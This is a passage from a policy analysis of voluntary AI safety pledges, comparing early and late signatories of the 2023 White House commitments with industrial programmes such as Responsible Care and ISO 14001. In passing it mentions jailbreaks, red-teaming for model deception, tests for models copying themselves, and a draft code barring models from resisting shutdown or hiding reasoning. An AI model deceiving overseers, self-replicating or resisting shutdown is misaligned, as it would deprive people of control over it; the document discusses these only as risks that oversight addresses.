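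The widest gap between first signatories and later joiners was in rewards for people who report flaws. The commitment let a company either set up a new reward scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks despite keeping the promise. If either counts, all seven first signatories kept this promise, but only one of the eight later joiners, Adobe, did.

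Secrecy probably doesn't explain this difference, since a reward scheme that nobody knows about attracts few reports. But some later joiners may have come closer to keeping the promise than their scores suggest. Cohere had an invitation-only scheme but described it too briefly to earn a point, while Inflection got a point for a closed pilot. Salesforce also had a scheme but didn't say that it covered the company's AI systems.

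### Early signing, the Frontier Model Forum and the frontier

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with an entry test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they signed the commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. These six are also all of the first signatories except Inflection. They averaged 74.4%, and the lowest of them were 13 points above IBM, the highest-scoring later joiner.

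Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average and no higher than any of the eight companies in that group. So the early signatory did no better than the later joiners outside the Forum, and there are no later joiners inside it to compare. One company is too little evidence to conclude that early signing makes no difference. Inflection was also an unusual case, because Microsoft had hired two of its three co-founders and much of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the study's cut-off date.

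Membership of the Forum might improve a company's conduct, because members can learn from one another and may not want to look careless in front of their peers. The four founders averaged 78.3%, while Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months, each scored 66.7%. The gap could mean that membership gradually improves conduct, or that the most safety-conscious companies founded the Forum.

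The Forum also selects members for qualities that counted in a company's favor in the study. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), an applicant must have a track record of safety, "demonstrated through documentation, safety review processes and research and evaluation". A company with enough documentation to get into the Forum would probably do well in a study of published documents, even if joining had no effect on the company. The Forum admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models, so membership also partly reflects how close a company is to the frontier.

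Membership in the Frontier Model Forum also earned companies points directly, because Wang and colleagues gave every member two of the 30 available points for sharing information through it. However, the Forum announced its first information-sharing agreement in March 2025, almost three months after the study's cut-off date, though members may have shared information less formally before then. Without the two indicators behind those points, the gap between members and the other ten companies shrinks from 33.8 percentage points to 30.5, so the points for membership explain only a small part of it.

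The effects of signing early, belonging to the Forum and being close to the frontier can't be separated in these sixteen companies. The authors think the commitments suited the first companies' businesses better. If so, a frontier developer that signed late might keep its promises about as well as OpenAI, and a maker of office software that signed first might do badly. Officials could then expect lower scores as they recruited companies further from the frontier, even if every new signatory was sincere. But if companies tend to sign late because they care less about safety, they would still keep their promises less well even if the commitments suited their businesses perfectly.

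### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore keep its red-teaming promise by testing its models thoroughly in private and still score zero, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some zeros went to companies that had reported doing part of what they promised. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but got no points because it hadn't explained clearly enough what they covered or how they worked. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but got no point for that.

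A first signatory could lose points in the same way. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that outsiders had red-teamed Amazon's models. A month after the cut-off date, Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and deception by models. A fuller public account of this work might have earned Amazon the point. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because the details could help a thief.

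The later joiners may have lost more points than the first signatories because some criteria didn't suit them. One point required tests for every risk on the list, including dangers such as a model copying itself, and another required published tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. The September text required companies to look only for dangers relevant to their models. None of the eight later joiners earned either point. Even if all of them had earned both, their average would have risen to about 51%, which would close about a quarter of the gap and leave them almost 18 points behind the first signatories.

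The study also didn't test whether each flagship model was powerful enough for the promises to apply. It scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model well behind the industry's best, although the model-specific promises in the July text covered only models beyond the industry frontier. The scores therefore show how closely a company's public conduct matched the commitments, and a missing point may not mean the company broke a promise.

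Timing explains very little of the gap between the two 2023 groups, since the first signatories had 17 months before the cut-off date and the September group had more than 15. Apple had only five months, so its 13.3% is weak evidence about late signing in general. Apple had described some red-teaming without specifying which risks it covered, and had announced plans to label AI-generated images but hadn't shown that it was doing so.

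### Points for work done before signing

A high score isn't evidence that signing changed a company's conduct, because the researchers searched for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023 and accepted some older evidence. Salesforce's point for protecting children was based on a 2019 document, and both of Meta's points for helping with society's great challenges were based on projects it had described in 2022.

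The outside red-teaming scores are the clearest example. The four later joiners that earned this point (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) all earned it for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at a hacker conference in August 2023. They signed the commitments the following month, so the signatures can't have caused them to join the event. Government pressure may have played a part, since the White House had backed it.

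This supports the objection that companies promise what they already do. But a practice that began before a company signed could have become more thorough or more regular afterwards, and yes-or-no scores can't show that.

### What other reviewers checked

Journalists and campaigners who checked on the commitments focused mostly on the first signatories. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review published a year after the first signing, found that companies had kept them unevenly. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta's reward schemes for reporting flaws left out jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

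Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, citing a 2023 company document as evidence that the scheme covered such problems. The two assessments contradict each other on a question that should be fairly easy to check, which is another reason not to read too much into small differences in the scores.

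Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming too, based on its o1 model. But Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week. One whistleblower said, "We basically failed at the process." The first signatories' higher scores are good evidence that more of them had these practices, but weaker evidence that they carried them out well.

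All the companies Transformer criticised by name were first signatories. Wang and colleagues describe a similar review by Melissa Heikkilä for *MIT Technology Review*, which contacted only the first seven companies and got replies from six. The Brennan Center planned a report on all the signatories for February 2025, but told companies it would judge them largely by their own written accounts. Such accounts can be generous. Google's reply, for example, listed its signature on the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary, as evidence that it was keeping its promise to share information about risks.

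Reporters have good reason to start with the companies that have the most capable models. But if they rarely check the others, later joiners can benefit from the pledge's reputation with less risk of being caught breaking it. A company like Scale AI could reasonably expect far fewer questions from reporters and independent researchers than a first signatory could. Weak scrutiny might therefore partly explain weak compliance among later joiners, and publishing regular scores for every signatory might improve compliance.

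### How to find out whether signing changed anything

To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed with that of similar companies that never did. Suppose later joiners followed 8 of the 30 practices just before signing and 14 a year later. If similar non-signers went from 8 to 13 over the same year, signing accounts for about one of the six new practices. If the non-signers stayed at 8, signing could account for all six, provided that the two groups had been improving at the same rate beforehand. Otherwise, the signers might just have been companies already planning to improve.

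Researchers could start with the data that Wang and colleagues released. They could date the evidence behind each of the later joiners' 107 points and count how many came from practices that began after 12 September 2023, the day the group signed. They could then score similar non-signers for the same months. Mistral AI and Samsung are possible candidates, but both made their own promises by signing the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so a clean comparison would cover only about eight months.

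It would still miss anything companies did in private. A better study would give independent reviewers confidential access to signatories and non-signatories, and have them apply the same tests to each. Non-signatories would have little reason to agree unless a regulator or a large customer asked them to.

The 2026 accord gives researchers another chance to compare later joiners with the first signatories, because they can record what companies do before any more of them sign. No one seems to have published scores for the six signatories' compliance yet, and no later joiners seem to have been reported. Several of the steps Rugaber and colleagues describe would suit a before-and-after check because a company either has them in place or doesn't, such as an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports.

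Microsoft and Amazon would be especially useful cases because either one, if it signed now, would be a later joiner that also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a combination that didn't exist among the 2023 signatories. Researchers could then see whether a Forum member that signed late kept its promises as well as those that signed first. But once the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, it will be much harder to tell whether a company hired its auditor because of the accord or because of the law.

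## What older industrial programmes show about late joiners

Researchers have compared early and late signatories in older industries, where the records are much better than in AI. In the 1990s, many American power companies and chemical manufacturers joined voluntary environmental programmes, while others in the same industries did not. Both groups had to report their emissions to the federal government, so economists could track members and non-members for years using the same measures. Companies often calculate these figures themselves, but they are legally required to do so, and the figures don't depend on how well a company describes its intentions.

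Comparing members with non-members can miss a standard that spread to both groups. Suppose a programme's members cut their emissions by 10%, and non-members, under pressure to match them, did the same. The difference between the groups would be zero, just as it would be if neither had changed. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether non-members changed course after the programme began, and most of the studies don't look at that.

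### Power companies that signed late

The closest parallel to the White House commitments is the Climate Challenge, which the American electricity industry negotiated with the Department of Energy. In 1993 President Clinton had promised to return the country's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was looking into tradable emission permits. The power companies hoped to show that no new law was necessary. Each signatory set its own targets and reported on them every year. Companies faced no penalty from the department for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

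*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 large investor-owned power companies, which produced 61% of American utilities' electricity between 1995 and 2000. Sixty-two of them helped negotiate the rules and then signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never signed.

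| Compared with the 49 companies that never signed | 62 early joiners | 21 late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Support for environmental laws among their states' members of Congress | Higher | No clear difference |
| Membership of the main trade association | More likely | No clear difference |
| Earlier spending on air pollution controls | Higher | Lower |
| Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, 1996–2000 | Lower | No clear difference |

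Only the early joiners did better on carbon dioxide emissions than the companies that never signed. When Delmas and Montes-Sancho took all 83 signatories together, they found no significant difference from non-signatories. Greener companies may have been more likely to sign, so the researchers first estimated each company's chances of signing early, late or never from its size, its state's politics and similar facts. They then tested whether those chances explained its emissions. This reduces, but can't remove, the risk of crediting the programme with cuts that would have happened anyway.

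The size of the early joiners' advantage is uncertain. The paper reports a 14.1% reduction for them, but in its worked example emissions fall by about 70%, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. The estimate for late joiners is also imprecise, because there were only 21 of them, and it doesn't rule out real cuts.

The late joiners' reasons for signing are partly guesswork, since nobody seems to have asked them. They faced no more political pressure at home than the companies that stayed out, so that doesn't explain their decision. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that they wanted to be associated with respected early joiners, and perhaps feared criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, the nonprofit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly for failing to join. We would expect a norm to bring criticism on companies that don't join, but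 a company could answer that criticism just by signing.

The timing may also have made it seem harmless to sign and do nothing. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that the signatories had promised cuts equal to 45% of what the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. A company that signed after that could assume the programme would look successful whatever the company did. Late joiners also had more to do, because they had spent less on pollution controls than early joiners or non-signers. Anyone who used the list of signatories to find careful companies would have ranked late joiners above non-signers, although their past spending suggested the opposite.

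There is no sign that the Climate Challenge became a standard for the companies outside it. The study used those companies mainly for comparison, so it provides little evidence of how they responded to the programme. But if a standard had spread, emissions per unit of electricity should have fallen across the industry. After allowing for other factors, they were higher in 2000 than in 1996.

Late joiners seem to have behaved similarly in at least one other programme, WasteWise, a federal effort to reduce municipal rubbish. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite it as a case in which companies that joined late did not follow up, referring to a study of free-riding by Delmas and Keller (2005). The Environmental Protection Agency typically encouraged well-known organisations to take the lead in such programmes and hoped that others would follow, much as the White House did in 2023. The Climate Challenge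 suggests that those others may sign but do nothing more.

As with the AI commitments, weaker scrutiny of late joiners might explain part of the gap, since the early joiners in the Climate Challenge were more visible and depended more on regulators. But the early joiners had also already invested in cleaner equipment. If that is why they did better, watching late joiners more closely would probably achieve less.

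### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The late joiners in the chemical industry were harder to tell apart from the founders. Public opinion of the industry collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt them. The practices included efforts to reduce pollution, but they set no level a company had to reach. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

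King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tracked 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. In 1990, the members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier for their size and type. Membership among the firms in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The newcomers were also large and relatively dirty, but being well known no longer clearly affected whether a firm joined.

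Pressure probably brought some of these newcomers in, but the study can't show how many. Members of the trade association had to take part in Responsible Care, so a company might have joined for the association's lobbying and accepted the environmental codes as a condition. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, points out that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. Outside pressure is therefore a good explanation for why the programme existed, but a weaker one for why a particular firm joined in 1994.

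Joining did not noticeably change what the newcomers did. Between 1990 and 1996, members on average improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which allows for lasting differences between firms. That comparison depends on firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is the closest thing to a test of late joiners. But few firms switched, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

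Before 1990, members and non-members of Responsible Care were improving at about the same rate. Afterwards, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have affected non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If they are right, Responsible Care put pressure on those companies while protecting its members from it.

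Other explanations are possible. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, but a law that applied to everybody doesn't easily explain why only non-members sped up. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's general progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in the early years, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

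*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, looked more closely at whether the kind of company that joined could explain the poor results. It covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. The method relied on companies joining on behalf of all their plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for it. If it then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By comparing plants like that one with similar plants whose owners didn't join, the researchers could get closer to the effect of membership itself.

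The study found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than equivalent plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%. Such pollution was falling by 6% a year at the average plant, so the increase would have offset more than a year of normal progress.

Before any correction for which firms joined, however, this kind of pollution fell faster among members than non-members between 1990 and 2000, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6%. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's result therefore depends heavily on their correction, and the raw figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that non-members were making faster progress. The two studies did measure different things, pollution per employee in one and changes in each firm's total emissions in the other. Even so, the acceleration among non-members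 is better treated as a promising clue that a standard arose than as proof.

By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the Responsible Care text, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had based programmes on it. Counting adopters would have made the programme look successful, even though the American studies found no sign that it had reduced members' pollution.

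### Which companies a programme attracts

Some companies behave well without joining anything. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sorts companies by whether they join a programme and whether they improve. "Leaders" do both, "free riders" do neither, "laggards" join without improving, and "loners" improve without joining. A loner may already use a different system or think that membership would associate it with worse companies. For AI, this means that a campaign to embarrass every company that hasn't signed could target some careful companies while overlooking all the laggards that have signed.

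The same paper describes a study in which Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

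Lenox offers expulsion as a likely explanation, but four programmes are too few to prove it. The comparison also covers only who joined, so it doesn't show whether members or outsiders changed afterwards. But it suggests that a few expulsions could improve later recruitment, because companies that only wanted the good name would have less reason to apply. Expulsion may be one of the few penalties that rivals can use on one another, because American competition law restricts joint punishments such as boycotting a company or raising its costs.

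### A standard with outside auditors

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization introduced in 1996, adds the outside audits that Responsible Care lacked. A company following it sets environmental goals, assigns people to meet them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Independent auditors certify that the company has this system. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 doesn't set limits on pollution.

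*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a companion paper, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined whether nearly 3,700 facilities obeyed the Clean Air Act. They concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without joining, even after accounting for each facility's past compliance.

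The "weak sword" of the title is the programme's limited power to monitor and punish. Audits therefore seem to have helped even without severe penalties or published findings. That counts in favour of the audits in the 2026 accord, although with ISO 14001 outsiders can at least find out whether a factory is certified.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, summarise a 2005 study by King and others, which found that outsiders could learn from certification about a company's efforts to manage its environmental effects, but that certification was not associated with lower emissions. Vidovic and her colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Michael Russo that is more useful on timing. Russo found that early adopters of ISO 14001 had lower emissions, and that emissions fell the longer a facility had been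 certified.

Both findings could be true, but they have different implications for late joiners. If early adopters do better because of the kind of companies they are, late joiners may stay behind permanently. If a facility improves with each year of practice, late joiners should eventually catch up, and an assessment soon after they join will understate how well they will eventually do.

The ISO 14001 studies provide less evidence about why facilities joined late, or whether uncertified ones felt they had to keep up. If uncertified facilities improved because of the standard, comparing them with certified ones would understate the standard's total effect.

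### Tightening Responsible Care after sixteen years

The chemical industry eventually added auditors to Responsible Care, which makes it a rare test of whether an organisation can start with a weak text and strengthen it later. The industry's association added voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced in 2002 that independent certification would become compulsory. The requirement took effect in 2005, sixteen years after the programme began, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

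One reason for the change was that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues, so membership no longer distinguished a company much from its competitors. Criticism from researchers also helped. According to a federal report that Andrew King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. When the Duke Chronicle covered that work in 2002, the programme's defenders pointed to its new management system and to outside checks on security.

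The rise from 13% to 75% also means that, by 2002, companies outside the association had to follow most of the original practices. This is the clearest case in these programmes of a standard that bound everyone, but only through legislation. The figures don't show whether legislators borrowed from Responsible Care or would have passed the same rules without it.

Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, before and after certification by auditors became compulsory. Their preliminary results show that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants after the change, though members' plants polluted more throughout the period. Certification seems to have brought a one-time drop in emissions, since members' yearly rate of decline didn't change significantly.

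Even that may be too generous to the programme, because the researchers counted a company as a member only if it had obtained certification. A company that quit to avoid the auditors would not count against the programme. The researchers also treated each plant as either a member or a non-member for the whole period, so their results can't show whether companies that joined late responded differently to the audits. The case does show that a weak programme can add auditors later. On a similar timetable, an AI company that promised to test its models would face its first compulsory audit around 2039.

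### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Free-riding is usually harder in a small group, and only a few companies train frontier models, whereas King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms. But many later joiners are likely to come from the much larger number of companies that build products on other firms' models, and free-riding will get easier as they join.

The nuclear industry also had few companies, and its voluntary programme has a much better reputation than Responsible Care. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox report the political scientist Joseph Rees's view that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But nuclear operators faced less competition than chemical companies because the government regulated their business, and a powerful regulator oversaw them. The institute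 twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI companies are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no federal regulator with that kind of power.

AI practices also change faster than the industrial practices in these studies. King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals from 1987 to 1996 because the chemicals' toxicity didn't change. A safety test that was demanding in 2023 may reveal very little about a model released in 2026. This makes free-riding easier, since a company can keep running the test it promised long after the test has stopped being useful. A management standard like ISO 14001 works better when practices change because it requires companies to keep revising their own goals, but outsiders then find it harder to judge those goals.

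The worst harms from AI may be rare and very large, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. Factories pollute every year, so a careless one soon builds up a bad record. A developer that neglects its defences against misuse may go for years without a disaster and look just as safe as its careful rivals. King and Lenox similarly left accidents out of their measure of performance because they happen too seldom to show much about a particular firm. Their study could therefore have missed an effect on accidents.

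The prospect of a disaster can also discourage free-riding, at least among the largest companies. Lenox notes that investors marked down other chemical firms after Bhopal. Firms with that much to lose have good reason to help or pressure careless ones. But a trade association can protect their shared reputation by improving the industry's image instead of its safety. King and Lenox think this may be part of why Responsible Care disappointed.

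They also warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because it relied on elaborate public reporting rules. AI has nothing comparable yet. The incident reports that California now requires could start a similar record, but they come only from developers of the largest models, so they probably omit most of the companies that joined the 2023 commitments late.

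## What staying out has cost companies

If later signatures turn a pledge into a standard, refusing to sign should hurt a company. It might lose customers or access to officials, face hostile coverage or questions from investors, or give in and sign. At least four new pledges have been open to AI companies since May 2024. As far as outsiders can tell, refusing has done companies very little harm, and some that signed have had more trouble than those that didn't.

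### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later.

Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul text set a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to explain what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with such a framework.

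| Framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul announcement | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| June or July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the first sixteen companies and two of the four that joined later had a framework by then. Four companies are far too few for a comparison, and some of the eight without a framework may have published related documents that METR didn't count.

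Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the pledge, Google's by only four days, so for them it described existing practice. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, and it is some of the better evidence that an AI pledge has changed what signatories do.

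The Seoul commitments had much less visible effect on companies that hadn't signed them. Apple, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek never joined, so campaigners couldn't accuse them of breaking the commitments or missing a deadline, and pressed signatories instead. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. When it missed that date, a watchdog group called The Midas Project publicized the delay, and xAI published the final version in August. In a letter that same month, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information.

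Even with its bad publicity, xAI didn't obviously lose business. In July 2025, while xAI's final framework was overdue, the US Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all had frameworks, received contracts with the same ceiling. The department may have wanted several suppliers and given little thought to any of their pledges, but that would still mean xAI's overdue framework didn't matter to a very large customer.

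Signing didn't protect Zhipu from the American government either. It was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign in Seoul. Eight months later the Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's military and put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on that list at the time, so officials evidently weren't choosing companies by whether they had signed.

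### Microsoft and Amazon since the accord

The 2026 White House accord should be a better test, because Microsoft and Amazon are based in the United States, whose president hosted the signing. Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it didn't sign. Amazon may not have refused, since Jeff Bezos, who was at the lunch, is no longer its chief executive and may not have been there to commit it to anything.

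Reluctance to accept rules is not a very convincing explanation for Microsoft's absence. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that on 14 September, two weeks before the accord, the company published a draft code of conduct that would bar its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, was calling for the leading developers to coordinate on safety. He thought this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). Giving an interview is much easier than undergoing an audit, but someone who wanted to avoid outside scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer that. Microsoft may have disliked a text that a competitor had drafted, or wanted more than a few days to read it.

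Since then the six signatories have met with the administration about what the promises require, while the other two companies have not. In early December the six agreed dates with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

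The accord now has a timetable. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, while Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so for now it is safer to say that the deadlines are public and have no known penalty.

Missing such meetings could put companies at a disadvantage. If the administration later makes the audits compulsory, the six will have helped decide what an audit involves, and Microsoft and Amazon will have to comply with the result. But so far the task force has not dealt only with signatories. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force announced it would engage with frontier model developers generally. Its leaders also warned "all SI companies", the administration's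 abbreviation for super intelligence, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the warning came as one of the leaders was setting up a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents.

That warning is the closest the government has come to treating the accord's subject as a duty for every company. But it doesn't put companies that refuse to sign at a greater disadvantage, because it applies to signatories in the same way. A company that reports its incidents promptly would satisfy the task force without signing.

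Microsoft and Amazon drew a few headlines in the first week for staying out of the accord. No prominent report describes a customer leaving either company over it, or a shareholder demanding an explanation. By 6 December, ten weeks after the signing, neither had joined, and the accord still had six signatories.

### The Paris Call

Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that autumn. President Emmanuel Macron of France released it on 9 November 2026, when he hosted about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. Six governments also signed.

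In the declaration, companies that develop frontier models promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they know of. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks force, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

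Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Coverage mentioned their absence, but CeSIA criticised the text that others had signed. A company that stays out of a weak pledge can at least avoid criticism for the pledge's weakness.

The Paris Call is also the clearest case of open membership among these pledges, because the Canadian government's page invites new endorsements. The additions so far have been countries. A day later, the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), listed nine governments instead of six, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies instead of ten, omitting Sakana AI. Nobody seems to have explained the omission, which may be a clerical error.

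The wording also differs slightly between copies. The signatories state that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list, but the Canadian copy doesn't. This uncertainty matters because the text's main weakness is that it assigns no one to check compliance.

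### The Dumfries House Principles

Less than four weeks later, on 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private policy discussions, published ten principles that were even softer, at a reception in Buckingham Palace. The foundation had guided confidential talks after King Charles gathered AI executives at Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September.

*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to reach people fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as values, which seems right. They come closest to engineering in a line, quoted by LaCasse, that developers will build models that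 are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but an auditor would struggle to fail anyone on that wording.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon seem to have helped write the Dumfries House Principles on AI and welcomed them, rather than signed them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls all of these companies except Amazon signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the principles have no list of signatories. The drafting body's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), supports Faisal. It lists participants from all six companies as contributors to the text and does not describe anyone as having signed.

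| Pledge | Most checkable promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Publish a framework with limits on risk | February 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclose models' abilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | None | None |

### Do companies pick the cheapest pledge?

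With so many texts, a company could accept only those that require nothing new of it. The next table shows which of the four pledges that have signatories each of fourteen developers and suppliers has signed, and whether it is among the six companies that the Ditchley Foundation named.

| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul | Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First group | First group | Yes | Yes | Named |
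| OpenAI | First group | First group | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Google | First group | First group | Yes | – | Named |
| Microsoft | First group | First group | – | Yes | Named |
| Meta | First group | First group | Yes | – | – |
| Amazon | First group | First group | – | – | Named |
| Nvidia | Later | Later | Yes | – | Named |
| Cohere | Later | First group | – | Yes | – |
| xAI | – | First group | Yes | – | – |
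| Mistral AI | – | First group | – | Yes | – |
| Apple | Later | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | First group | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash doesn't always mean that a company refused to sign. Nobody is known to have offered the White House texts to a Chinese company, and "other major technology companies" joined the Dumfries House talks without being named. Still, the accord and the Paris Call were only six weeks apart. Fourteen companies signed at least one of them, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

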